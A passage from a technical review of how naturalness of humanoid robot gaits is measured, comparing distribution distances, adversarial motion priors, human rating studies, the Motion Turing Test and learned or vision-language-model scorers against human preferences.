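### Single clips and repeated strides

The Fréchet distance can't be used to score one clip, because a single clip has no covariance. Setting the standard deviation to zero gives misleading scores. In the example with human strides of 0.5 m and 0.9 m, a single stride of 0.7 m would score 0.04 and a real stride of 0.5 m would score 0.08. The 0.7 m stride gets the better score because it is closer to the average, even though no person took it.

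The distance also doesn't help much in finding a rare fault in a large set. If human strides averaged 0.7 m and a policy matched them except for a 10 cm stumble in one stride in a hundred, the distance would be about 0.0001.

The loop is different because its fault is in the set as a whole. Suppose that in human walking both hips swing 20° either side of their middle position, and their angles vary randomly around this pattern with a standard deviation of 2°. The table gives each gait's Fréchet distance from human walking, using the two hip angles at random moments as the features. Every gait except the loop has the same random variation as people, and the shuffle has 40% of the normal swing.

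| Gait | Distance (degrees squared) |
|---|---|
| Good walk | 0 |
| Limp | 21 |
| Shuffle | 141 |
| Hop | 655 |
| Glide | 0 |
| Loop | 4 |

The hop and the limp have the right means and variances at each hip but the wrong relationship between the hips. The loop scores above zero only because it lacks the human variation. If the reference included many people and the standard deviation were 5°, the loop's distance would rise to about 25. Detecting the glide would require a feature such as foot speed, which the foot-based distance in *MotionPersona* includes.

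The distance does not show whether a policy varies too little or too much. In the first stride example, standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.3 m are equally far from the human 0.2 m. Chen's alternative measure adds a sign to distinguish the two cases. Motion researchers more often report diversity separately, as the average distance between the features of randomly chosen clips. The best diversity value is that of recorded movement, and a loop cut into identical strides would score 0.

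### The adversarial motion prior as a distance

The classifier in an adversarial motion prior also compares two distributions. Peng and colleagues note that its training objective minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence, another measure of the gap between them. Let p_M be how common a movement is in the recordings and p_π how common it is in the policy's output. The classifier's ideal output is then

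D = (p_M − p_π) / (p_M + p_π)

and the style reward becomes 1 − (p_π / (p_M + p_π))². When the movement is equally common in both, D is 0 and the reward is 0.75. If such a classifier received stride lengths, a stride of 0.7 m in the two-group example would earn 0, because no human stride has that length. An ideal classifier would therefore detect the difference that the Fréchet distance misses.

An ideal classifier would also discourage repetition. A policy that used only a tenth of the recorded movements would produce each one ten times too often and receive a reward of about 0.17. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Zhang and colleagues cite collapse into the style of particular recordings as one reason for using their Generative Motion Prior instead. The classifier also receives only two successive body states at a time, so it cannot check whether one whole stride is identical to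 the next.

The style reward is a poor substitute for a fixed metric because the classifier that computes it changes as the policy improves and differs between training runs. A policy that scores 0.7 with its own classifier may be further from human movement than one that scores 0.6 with a stricter classifier.

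## Human ratings of naturalness

People can also rate a gait by watching it. If "natural" means that a gait looks natural to observers, their ratings are the standard for checking the other metrics. But ratings depend on the question asked, the body shown performing the gait and the people who answer, so the same gait can score well in one study and badly in another.

### Ratings, choices and rankings

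On a rating scale, viewers give each clip a number, for example from 0 for completely robotic to 5 for completely human-like. The average ratings show how much two gaits differ. However, one viewer's 3 may be another's 4, and human movement does not always get the top score. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people rated speech gestures on a simulated Unitree G1. Human gestures retargeted to the robot averaged 2.67 out of 5 for human-likeness, below the 3.45 for gestures from the paper's method. A robot's rating is therefore hard to interpret without ratings for recorded human movement shown on the same display.

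In a forced choice, viewers see two clips and pick one, so they don't need to agree on what a score of 3 means. *RoboGesture* (2026) compared five methods on 20 audio clips, which gives ten pairs of methods per clip and 200 comparisons. Each of 100 participants judged 40 of them, so each comparison received about 20 judgments. Forced choices show which motion people prefer, but the preferred motion may still look unnatural, as when a limp is compared with a hop.

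Some studies let viewers answer "no clear difference". Sadikoglu and colleagues exclude these ties and report W/(W + L), where W and L are the numbers of choices for and against their method. If 30 viewers prefer the method's gait, 10 prefer the other and 60 see no clear difference, the result is 75%, although most viewers had no preference.

Elo scores, which come from chess, combine many pairwise choices into one ranking. The expected probability that viewers prefer A to B is

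P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 400 points to 91%. *StayStill* (2026), a dataset of idle animations, found the scores that best explain 1,971 choices. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants and kept each person's answers together, since one person's answers are not independent of each other.

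Elo scores are relative to the other motions in the study, so 1,200 points in one study can't be compared with 1,200 in another. They also require consistent preferences, because no set of scores can match viewers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If a study compares only two methods, as *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) does, the scores add no information beyond the win rate.

### Walkers made of dots

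Viewers need very little detail to recognize a gait. In 1973, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson introduced point-light displays, which show a moving person only as dots at the head and main joints. People recognize a walker when the dots move together but not when their positions are scrambled. Newborns as young as two days prefer biological motion to other motion, according to *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Adults can also infer a walker's gender, age, identity and emotional state from the dots, according to *Further Explorations of the Facing Bias in Biological Motion Perception*.

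However, dots also reveal the body's proportions. Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld (2023), in *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification*, asked 209 people to tell men from women in still, front-view images of the dots. As the title indicates, movement added little to what the still images conveyed. A test of movement alone should therefore give every figure the same proportions as well as the same surface.

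### The Motion Turing Test

Li and colleagues applied this idea to humanoid robots in March 2026. A robot passes their Motion Turing Test if observers cannot tell from its movement whether it is a robot or a person. Their dataset contains 500 clips of people and 500 of robots, covering 15 kinds of action and 11 humanoid models. Of the robot clips, 257 show real machines, many of them at robot conferences and competitions, and 243 come from simulation. The human clips show ten volunteers and people in YouTube videos. Each rater spent about 17 hours scoring all 1,000 clips.

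| Action | People | Simulated robots | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | – | 2.61 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.50 | 2.26 |
| Running | 3.73 | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.97 | 1.20 |

Real robots scored 1.31 points lower than people for walking and 2.26 points lower for running. People averaged 3.92 for walking, so 3.92 is a more realistic target for a walking robot than 5.

The simulated robots reproduced human recordings that other researchers had retargeted. Their running was therefore based on human running, but it scored 1.28 points lower than people's running. Retargeting, the robot's body and the conversion to a common body model could all have lowered the score. A real robot's low score may likewise not be due entirely to its policy.

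Li and colleagues left out five of the 30 raters, who were both in the quarter whose scores were furthest from the group's average and in the quarter whose rankings agreed with it least. Without them, the average rank correlation between a rater and the group rose from 0.52 to 0.55. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.) Both figures use the same group average, so the increase follows directly from dropping raters with low correlations. Such a rule can also exclude people with a consistent but unusual idea of natural movement.

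The remaining raters typically differed from the group's average by about one point, so a single person's score for a clip is unreliable. Averages are much more stable. If all raters were equally reliable and made independent errors, the averages from two groups of 25 would correlate at about 0.9.

Only one of the ten human averages listed in the paper, the one for jumping, is higher than the 4.36 for XPeng's IRON robot. IRON had already attracted attention in 2025, when the company cut it open to prove that nobody was inside, according to ISPR's *Chinese company’s new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* (2025). If the clips came from publicity footage, they probably show the robot at its best. The raters graded the clips instead of guessing whether each showed a person or a robot, so the 4.36 does not show how often they would have mistaken IRON for a person.

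A low score doesn't prove that a robot made the movement either, because volunteers who imitated robots also scored low. Li and colleagues suggest that human-likeness also involves intention and the ability to adapt, which raters can hardly judge from a five-second clip that doesn't show the surroundings.

### Robots on a human skeleton

To remove the robots' appearance, Li and colleagues estimated every pose with GVHMR, a program for reconstructing human movement from video. They chose it after testing four programs on 50 robot videos with 14 joints marked by hand. GVHMR's average error was 28 pixels, compared with 58 to 66 for the others. But after each estimated pose was aligned with the marked joints, GVHMR's error was 25.3 pixels and the next best program's was 25.4. GVHMR's advantage over that program was therefore in placing the body correctly in the image, rather than in estimating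 its pose.

These errors also don't show how the program changes movement over time. It may make a stiff robot look more human, because it was trained on people, or the robot's proportions may cause it to add jitter. The researchers inspected the clips frame by frame and removed those with jitter, distorted bodies or implausible poses. This protects the ratings from tracking failures, but it may also have removed some of the least natural movement, because a robot that really shook could look like a tracking failure. Izadpanah and colleagues, who use the same program on generated videos, warn that apparent faults may come from the reconstruction.

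A better check would compare the estimated pose with the angles the robot's joint sensors record. *Vision as Proprioception* (2026) does this for three humanoids, including the G1, and describes 3D pose estimation for whole humanoids as underexplored. *HumanoidPose* (2026) provides images, 3D poses and robot states for 13 humanoids. Repeating the Motion Turing Test with poses from the sensors would show how much GVHMR affected the scores.

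### Three gaits and 51 viewers

In an earlier study of walking alone, *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023) trained three policies for a simulated humanoid 1.62 m tall. The first learned only by imitating reference trajectories, the second combined imitation with other rewards, and the third learned without imitation. The trajectories came from an optimizer that used a model of the robot, not from recordings of people. Fifty-one viewers watched one video of each gait and rated its naturalness and the coordination between legs and upper body on a five-point scale.

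| Training | Naturalness (median) | Coordination (median) | Cost of transport | Recovered from a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.59 | 25% |
| Imitation and other rewards | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 29% |
| No imitation | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 58% |

Viewers clearly preferred the two gaits with imitation, so a gait can look natural without coming from human data. The gait they rated highest was not the most efficient, and it recovered least often when researchers pushed the robot's torso. The second gait recovered from these pushes only half as often as the third, although the paper describes it as almost as robust.

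Each gait was shown in one video, so the ratings could partly reflect the choice of video. The scale also needs an explanation, because the median of 51 whole-number ratings cannot be 3.6. Viewers may have been able to give fractional ratings, or the figures may be averages of some kind.

### Neural networks as raters

Thirty people spent over 500 hours on the Motion Turing Test, so an automatic rater would save a lot of work. Li and colleagues trained PTR-Net to predict the average human rating from the body model's joint positions over time, using 80% of their clips for training and the rest for testing. They compared it with MotionBERT, an existing network for human movement that they adapted to the task, and with two vision-language models, which take in video and text and produce text.

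| Rater | Rank correlation with people | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PTR-Net | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| MotionBERT, adapted | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, worst prompt | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Undefined | 1.77 |

Qwen3-VL-Plus gave every clip the same score, so it produced no ranking to compare. PTR-Net's 0.68 is higher than the 0.55 of a typical human rater, which suggests that the network predicts the group's opinion better than one person does. But the comparison with Gemini is uneven, because PTR-Net learned from about 800 rated clips while Gemini received at most six examples. The results therefore show the value of training on human ratings more clearly than the limits of vision-language models.

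PTR-Net predicted a rating of 4.25 for IRON, close to the human rating of 4.36, although its training data did not include that robot. This is encouraging, but one robot is not enough to show that the network ranks new robots correctly. Its input also leaves out the body's travel through the room, so the network cannot distinguish the glide from a good walk at 1.1 m/s.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Infinite Motion*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated videos of a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a general video model, a version adapted to the robot, and an adapted version with an added penalty for changes in the robot's body. Gemini rated videos for 182 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and 20 people rated videos for 20 of those prompts.

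| Video model | Naturalness, people | Naturalness, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4.16 | 6.48 |
| Adapted | 5.96 | 6.67 |
| Adapted, with penalty | 6.24 | 6.68 |

The matching order is too little evidence for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini's scores faithfully reflect human perception, because a random ordering of three methods would match people's one time in six. People also rated the first two models 1.80 points apart, whereas Gemini's scores differed by only 0.19. Gemini's difference of 0.01 between the last two is too small to mean much, since the same method with a weaker penalty scored 6.60. Some of the general model's robots also visibly melted, which is a much more obvious fault than a limp.

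Ranking methods by their average scores is easier than scoring individual clips because random errors largely cancel in the averages. Suppose one method is really 0.5 points better than another, and a judge's score for each clip has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The judge would rank the methods correctly 59% of the time from one clip each, and 99% of the time from averages over 100 clips each. A judge can therefore rank policies well while being nearly useless for finding the bad strides of a single policy. Averaging does not help if the judge consistently favours one method for the wrong reason.

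In *NextMotionQA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement by comparing people's ratings of human movement generated from text with ratings from a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash. Each level of difficulty had three generation methods.

| Movement | Clips | Correlation per clip | Correlation per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 20 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Several actions in sequence | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
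| Separate instructions for body parts | 20 | 0.12 | −0.15 |

For sequences of actions, the model agreed only moderately with people on individual clips, but its average scores for the three methods agreed perfectly with theirs. Cao and colleagues conclude that such models are reliable for ranking methods on coarse criteria but not yet for judging details. The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the perfect agreement suggests, because with only three methods, even unrelated scores would have a correlation of 0.97 or more about one time in twelve. The low agreement on body parts is a concern for gaits, since a limp or a dragging foot may affect only one leg. However, the ratings covered both realism and how well the movement matched the instructions, so they do not directly measure how well the model detects a limp.

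Researchers have since refined the method. Izadpanah and colleagues ask a Qwen3-VL model which of two motions is more natural, then reverse their order and ask again, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Sadikoglu and colleagues judge motions with three models that were not used to design the rewards, so that no model grades a policy it helped to train. They also give these models facts from the simulator and report other measurements alongside the scores, because movement can look plausible even when the contact pattern is wrong.

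Simple physical checks may work better than vision-language models for some faults. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates a robot's joint positions from generated video, then checks for sudden jerks and for limbs that change length. The program's agreement with people about which videos contained physical errors was 25.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best vision-language model. However, the researchers had set its threshold using human labels, which gave it an advantage, and most of the videos showed robots handling objects rather than walking. Other automatic scorers include MotionCritic and HumanScore (Fang and Xiang, 2026).

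### A detector of robot movement

*I-Robot*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether a human made a movement instead of rating how human it looks. Its dataset covers 38 humanoid platforms and 11 kinds of action that people also perform. Its network has one branch for poses and another for the changes between them, which makes quick, small movements easier to detect. The network outperformed standard classifiers on this dataset.

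Such a detector can be a stricter test than human raters because it can detect differences too small or too brief for people to notice, such as a faint tremor in the knees. It may therefore identify a robot that raters accept as human. But if the robot and human clips had different frame rates or reconstruction errors, the detector could learn to tell them apart by those differences rather than by gait. Detection also does not measure quality, since a smooth, efficient gait could be easy to identify as a robot's. Testing the detector on people who imitate robots would show whether it recognizes robots or only stiff movement.

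### Display, raters and instructions

The displayed body affects how easily people notice faults. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Check*, put the same speech gestures on seven bodies, from a stick figure to a photorealistic reconstruction of a man. Viewers rated recorded gestures as more human-like than generated ones by 2.65 standard deviations on the realistic body, but by only 0.88 on the stick figure. Another 164 people chose between silent clips and also preferred the recordings more strongly on the realistic body. The plain body in the Motion Turing Test keeps metal shells from influencing the ratings, but it may also make small faults harder to see.

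People do not always judge only what they are told to judge. Du and colleagues told viewers to ignore the speech when rating human-likeness, but they still rated recorded human gestures lower when the gestures were paired with the wrong speech. A robot's arms may similarly influence someone asked to judge only its legs.

It is less clear how much expertise matters. The raters in the Motion Turing Test were students and researchers aged 20 to 30. Chaikovskaya and colleagues' viewers were 16 to 70 years old, and 39 of the 51 had never worked with walking robots. Nineteen had experience in a field related to human anatomy, but the study reports one median for everyone. Experts do not always agree with each other. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, eight specialists compared robot videos, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.4. With two equally common answers, that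 means agreeing about 70% of the time.

The wording of the question matters especially for the limp and the shuffle, because injured people limp and some older people shuffle. Raters might score both gaits highly if asked whether a person could move that way, but not if asked whether the walk looked healthy. Sadikoglu and colleagues asked which video better matches the requested behaviour, so raters could prefer the hop if the request was to hop.

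The display matters more for the other two gaits. Raters can see the glide's sliding foot only if the video shows the floor and the camera doesn't hide the movement by following the body. The loop repeats five times in a five-second clip at 1.0 m/s, perhaps too few for raters to notice that the strides are identical. They would have to see it walk at more than one speed to notice that it also keeps the same stride at every speed.

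## How often the metrics agree with human preferences

Researchers can also test a metric against human choices. They take pairs of motions that people have compared and calculate the metric's pairwise agreement, which is the share of pairs where it gives the better score to the motion people chose. Random guessing would give 50%, and a value far below that means the metric usually gives the better score to the motion people rejected.

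A metric's rate of agreement with human preferences also depends on which pairs of clips are in the test. Suppose a skating metric always favors the clip people prefer when only one of the two has sliding feet, and matches their preference half the time otherwise. Its agreement is 55% if such pairs make up a tenth of the test and 80% if they make up 60%.

### Fitting a score to choices

A neural network can learn a score from the same kind of data. A choice says which motion is better but not by how much, so researchers commonly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer A to B:

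P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The network computes the scores s_A and s_B from the two motions. Training adjusts the network to reduce −ln P, where P is the probability it assigns to the choice people made.

If the network gives one walk a score of 2.0 and another 0.5, the model predicts that people will prefer the first walk 82% of the time. When a person prefers the first walk, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. When a person prefers the second, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the scores towards each other about 4.5 times as strongly as it moves them apart in the first case.

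This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one point of s equal to about 174 Elo points. As with Elo scores, a high value means only that a motion would probably be preferred to the others in the training data.

### MotionPercept and MotionCritic

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, collected MotionPercept, the largest set of such choices for human movement at the time. Its 73,040 clips come from MDM and FLAME, two programs that generate movement from an action label or text. In each of 18,260 questions, an annotator saw four 2.5 s versions of the same action and picked the best one (or, for FLAME, the worst). Annotators could also answer that all four were good or all were bad, but did so in only 2.3% of questions. An annotation company recruited the ten annotators, five men and five women, from the general public.

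Each answer about MDM gives three pairs by matching the chosen clip with each of the others. The researchers trained a network called MotionCritic on 46,740 of these pairs, then tested it and 13 existing metrics on another 5,823. The table shows how often the metrics most relevant to gait agree with the human choice in a pair. For every metric except MotionCritic, a lower value counts as better.

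| Metric | All actions | Walking only |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 94.2% |
| Ground contact | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| Jerk | 65.5% | – |
| Physical Foot Contact | 64.8% | 77.8% |
| Acceleration | 64.3% | 78.0% |
| Joint-position error | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Floor penetration | 53.6% | 52.4% |
| Power spectrum similarity (NPSS) | 52.4% | – |

Acceleration and Physical Foot Contact agree with people much more often on walking than across all actions. On jumping, their agreement is only 53% and 52%, respectively. A steady walk needs little acceleration, so any excess is probably jitter, but a good jump needs a lot. Physical Foot Contact is also unreliable while the body is in the air. An agreement figure for all actions can therefore badly understate or overstate how useful a metric is for gait.

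The figures for position error and NPSS are low for another reason. The researchers compared each clip with a recording of the same kind of action, so a good walk that started on the other foot could have a large error.

When all ten annotators answered the same 312 questions, two annotators gave the same answer about 90% of the time. Agreement on pairs of clips was probably higher, because two people who pick different clips as the best of four contradict each other on only one of the three pairs. MotionCritic's 85% is therefore close to human agreement but below it.

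That comparison slightly overstates the network's agreement with people, because the network was trained on other answers from the same annotators. Wang and colleagues also split the data by annotator, so that the test included only people whose answers were not in the training data. Agreement fell to 80.1%, which is a better estimate for a new group of raters.

MotionCritic is less reliable when the two scores in a pair are close. Of the pairs it got wrong, 35% had scores within 0.73 of each other, compared with 9% of the pairs it got right. Among all pairs this close, it was right only about 59% of the time. An engineer using such a score to choose between two policies should treat a small difference on a single clip as a tie.

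Wang and colleagues also combined MotionCritic with acceleration, jerk, ground contact and Physical Foot Contact. The best combination reached 85.2%, against 85.0% for MotionCritic alone on the same pairs. They conclude that MotionCritic already captures most of what the simpler metrics measure. This is plausible, but the metrics may also have been combined poorly, since a combination of just the four simple metrics reached 66.5%, less than ground contact alone had reached on the full test set.

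### The Fréchet distance against user rankings

The Fréchet distance is computed on a set of clips, so pairwise agreement can't test it. Wang and colleagues therefore compared groups. They sorted 1,190 recordings of real people from the HumanAct12 collection by MotionCritic score and divided them into five equal groups. Five students who had not worked on MotionPercept compared clips from different groups, and the researchers converted the students' choices into Elo scores. The Elo scores followed the groups' average MotionCritic scores, but the Fréchet distances did not.

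The test puts the Fréchet distance at a disadvantage because each group has only 238 recordings, and the distance depends on which actions they happen to contain. A group with many jumps could be far from the usual mix of actions even if every jump were flawless. MotionCritic also had an advantage because its own scores defined the groups. The result is good evidence that a low Fréchet distance does not identify the cleanest recordings, but weaker evidence about whether the distance ranks policies correctly.

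The recordings were also a questionable standard. When people compared 120 of them with clips MDM generated for the same actions, they preferred the generated clip in 62.5% of cases and the recording in 15.8%. The outliers in the lowest-scoring group were artifacts in the data. A policy that matched these recordings perfectly would reproduce movement that people like less than MDM's.

An older study, *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (Voas, Huang and colleagues, 2023), tested the Fréchet distance on whole models. Online workers rated the naturalness of 1,400 clips from 0 to 4. The clips came from four motion generators and a set of recordings, with 280 from each. The researchers then correlated the ratings with each metric, first clip by clip and then using only the average for each of the five sources.

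| Metric | Correlation over clips | Correlation over five averages |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-position error, without the root | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Position error of the root | 0.04 | −0.74 |
| Fréchet distance | – | −0.27 |
| MoBERT, fitted to ratings | 0.53 | 0.99 |

A good error metric should have a strongly negative correlation, because lower errors should go with higher ratings. No existing metric came close for individual clips. The averages are harder to interpret because there are only five points, so a correlation weaker than about 0.88 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. They are therefore only weak evidence against the Fréchet distance (−0.27) and for the root error (−0.74).

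### Learned scores on new data

Voas and colleagues built their own metric, MoBERT, by training a network to judge whether a motion matches a text and then fitting its output to the human ratings. Its correlation of 0.53 was by far the highest for individual clips. Yet on MotionPercept, it agreed with people only 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Agreement varied widely between actions. It was 68% on walking but only 19% on lifting dumbbells, where MoBERT usually favoured the clips that people had rejected.

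MotionCritic may have a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues report 81.4% agreement on clips from FLAME, which the network had not seen in training. But *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports only 67.7% for the same network on the FLAME clips. Several simpler metrics have nearly the same scores in both papers, including 66.0% for Physical Foot Contact, so the two teams probably used the same pairs. If so, the difference must come from the network or from how they ran it. If the lower figure is right, MotionCritic is hardly better than Physical Foot Contact on movement from an unfamiliar source.

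Movement from a learned controller is even less like MotionCritic's training data than movement from FLAME. MotionCritic takes the joint rotations of a human body model, so a robot's movement has to be converted first, and its training clips contain the typical faults of motion generators. A physically simulated robot can't float or bend its limbs into impossible shapes, but it can walk with a persistent limp. These tests didn't measure how often MotionCritic would prefer a good walk to a limping one.

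### Movement that looks right but is not possible

Zhao and colleagues wanted a score that reflects physics as well as appearance. They trained a simulated body to copy each MotionPercept clip as closely as possible, and measured the clip's physical error by how much the copy differed from it. They then trained a network, also called PP-Motion, on the human choices and these errors. The last column below gives the rank correlation between each metric and the physical measure.

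| Metric | Agreement with people | Correlation with physical measure |
|---|---|---|
| PP-Motion | 85.2% | 0.62 |
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 0.32 |
| Physical Foot Contact | 64.8% | 0.50 |
| Floating | 55.1% | 0.32 |
| Skating | 52.5% | 0.13 |
| Floor penetration | 50.9% | 0.08 |

The paper says that PP-Motion aligns better with human perception than earlier work, but its advantage over MotionCritic is 0.1 percentage points, or about six pairs out of 5,823. Variants of PP-Motion trained in slightly different ways scored between 84.3% and 85.6%, so PP-Motion and MotionCritic are effectively tied.

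However, the difference in the last column is large. MotionCritic predicts human choices far better than Physical Foot Contact, but Physical Foot Contact is the better guide to whether a simulated body can perform the movement. In one pair shown in the paper, people preferred a clip in which the body floats and skates over a more physically plausible one. A good learned score therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot could perform the motion.

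The physical measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how well the simulated body learned to copy each clip. Extra training on individual FLAME clips reduced the average position error from 69 to 54 mm, so part of the original error came from the controller rather than the clip. A difficult but possible movement could still have a high physical error.

### Four policies following the same reference

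*HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, August 2026) is the comparison closest to learned gaits. It used four policies, GMT, TWIST2, SONIC and Humanoid-GPT, to control the same simulated humanoid as it tried to follow the same reference motions. These covered everyday movement, fast movement such as jumps and dance, interaction with objects, and movement on the ground. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics watched 6,000 pairs of synchronized clips, up to five seconds long, and either chose the better clip in each pair or answered that the clips were similar or that they could not compare them.

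The team trained a network called HumanScore (different from Fang and Xiang's HumanScore) on 80% of these judgments. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, and training pulls the two scores together for pairs that the researchers called similar. The table gives pairwise agreement on the remaining pairs, excluding ties, averaged over the four kinds of movement.

| Metric | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
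| HumanScore | 90.8% | 87.4–93.8% |
| Keypoint-position error | 84.1% | 79.7–88.0% |
| Joint-velocity error | 84.0% | 79.8–87.9% |
| Joint-angle error | 80.5% | 76.0–84.8% |
| Foot-contact agreement with the reference | 78.8% | 73.7–83.6% |
| Jerk | 72.3% | 67.5–76.9% |
| Acceleration | 69.3% | 64.2–74.1% |

HumanScore agrees with human preferences most often, but its interval slightly overlaps those for keypoint position and joint velocity. Because all the metrics were tested on the same pairs, an interval for the difference between two metrics would be a better comparison, but the paper does not give one. The agreement rates of the three pose and velocity errors are too close to rank.

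Many of the choices are easy because the policies differed greatly in skill. On everyday movement in the benchmark's test recordings, GMT completed 17% of the motions, TWIST2 60%, and SONIC and Humanoid-GPT 94% each. Every combination of two policies contributed the same number of pairs, so two thirds of the comparisons paired GMT or TWIST2 with one of the two stronger policies. A metric can do well on such pairs by detecting which robot is losing its balance. Engineers refining a gait more often need to tell two steady walks apart, which is harder.

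HumanScore could also have learned to recognize the policies and that, for example, SONIC's movement usually beats GMT's. Its input includes each policy's motor commands, which may well differ in recognizable ways. Liu and colleagues argue that the balanced pairings rule out an explanation based on one dominant match-up, but balance doesn't stop a network from learning which policies usually win. The test used new motions but the same four policies, robot and simulator, so it can't show how HumanScore would rate a fifth policy.

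HumanScore receives 539 numbers for each frame, including contact forces and other quantities that a simulator provides but a real robot may not measure. The human judges saw only video. Removing the measured contact information reduced agreement with the judges most clearly for movement on the ground. Agreement rose steadily as HumanScore received more of each clip, from one second up to five, because slides, drift and repeated shaking take time to develop.

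### Why the two studies give different figures

Position error agreed with human preferences 63% of the time in MotionPercept and 84% in *HumanTracker*. The main reason for the difference is probably that both robots in a *HumanTracker* pair were supposed to reproduce the same recorded movement exactly, so a large error was a real failure. Clips in MotionPercept had no recording to match.

The contact figures, 72% and 79%, are for different metrics. Foot-contact agreement in HumanTracker measures how closely the robot's contacts match the reference's. The ground-contact rule in MotionPercept uses no reference, so it can only check whether the contacts look plausible.

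Jerk needs no reference in either study, and its figures are closer together, at 65% and 72%. Both tests assume that less jerk is better, which may lower agreement. The jerk error of Cho and colleagues, which correlated better with human rankings than position error did, avoids this assumption. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) similarly subtracts the log dimensionless jerk of a generated gesture from that of the recorded one. The target is zero, so a gesture that is too smooth also scores worse.

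The raters also received different instructions. Wang and colleagues asked members of the public to choose the most natural clip and gave them examples of faults to reject, including stuttering movement, impossible poses and bodies that drift instead of walking. An expert then checked a tenth of each batch, and annotators had to redo the batch if they disagreed with the expert too often. The robotics researchers in *HumanTracker* first looked for falls and loss of balance. If neither robot had failed, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of locomotion and whole-body naturalness, in that order.

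Such a list can itself produce agreement between judges and metrics. Suppose one robot shakes slightly but walks with a natural arm swing, while the other is smooth but shuffles. A viewer without instructions might prefer the first. A judge told to compare jitter first will choose the second, which also has lower jerk. If visible jitter decides 40% of all pairs, and jerk matches the judge's choice on all of those pairs and, by chance, on half of the rest, its agreement is 70%. That is close to the 72% in *HumanTracker*, but it would reflect the instructions more than any general preference for smooth movement.

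The list of faults did not fully determine people's choices. Jitter came before sliding and naturalness on the list, yet jerk had one of the lowest rates of agreement with human preferences in the table. Perhaps falls decided many of the pairs, or average jerk reflects hard but normal landings more than the shaking people see. A second group could judge the same pairs without the list to show how much the instructions matter. This would also provide repeat judgments, which *HumanTracker* lacks because each pair was judged only once.

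### Symmetry and cost of transport

Neither study tested a symmetry index or cost of transport, but *Perception of gait patterns that deviate from normal and symmetric biped locomotion* (Handžić and Reed, 2015) directly tested what people notice about symmetry. Handžić and Reed used a mathematical model of two legs walking down a slope, so they could change one property of the gait at a time. They drew the legs as a human silhouette, seen from the side and rotated so that the ground looked level. Thirty-three people rated the videos on a seven-point scale from normal to very abnormal or impaired.

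The researchers measured asymmetry with the standard symmetry index. An index of 5% in either step length or swing time did not make the gait look significantly more impaired than a symmetric one, but an index of 13% did. This is consistent with healthy walkers, whose asymmetry Ellis puts below about 4%. The limp has a step-time index of 40%, so raters would almost certainly notice it.

Between those values, the index is less reliable. When Handžić and Reed simulated a stiff knee and made one shank heavier to compensate, a gait with asymmetries of 9% in swing time and 12% in step length did not look significantly abnormal. A heavier shank removed the step-length asymmetry, which would make the gait better by that measure alone, but it raised the swing-time asymmetry to 13%, and people noticed that the gait looked abnormal.

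A gait with a perfect symmetry index can also look abnormal. In six videos, the model took steps of equal length and duration, which would give a step-based symmetry index of 0%, but had one knee higher than the other. Raters found all six abnormal, and the four with the largest differences in knee height looked worse than anything else in the study.

In the same experiment, people did not notice when the normal walk ran 25% faster or slower, and they rated it only slightly worse at 50% faster. At 1.5 m/s, the loop takes about 22% more strides per second than a person who lengthens and quickens each stride equally, so viewers might well miss its fault even if they saw the loop at that speed.

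These thresholds apply to a pair of simulated legs without arms or a trunk, and some people may still see a difference that is not statistically significant. The results also don't include pairwise agreement, so symmetry can't be listed with jerk or foot contact in the tables above.

Cost of transport appears never to have been tested directly against ratings of naturalness on more than a handful of gaits. Chaikovskaya and colleagues compared three gaits, which are too few to establish a relationship, so cost of transport remains unvalidated as a measure of appearance.

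Research on runners suggests that people can't easily see energy use. The magazine Outside describes an experiment in which a team led by Robbie Cochrum sent one-minute videos of five runners to 121 coaches, from high school to international level. The coaches ranked the runners by how economically they ran, and the team compared the rankings with measured oxygen consumption. Neither experience nor coaching level predicted a coach's accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the task is difficult even for trained observers. Viewers who can't see energy use can hardly judge a gait's naturalness by it directly. They may still object to visible faults that often waste energy, such as shaking legs. If so, a metric that measures those faults would predict their ratings better than energy use would.

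## What happens when a metric becomes the training objective

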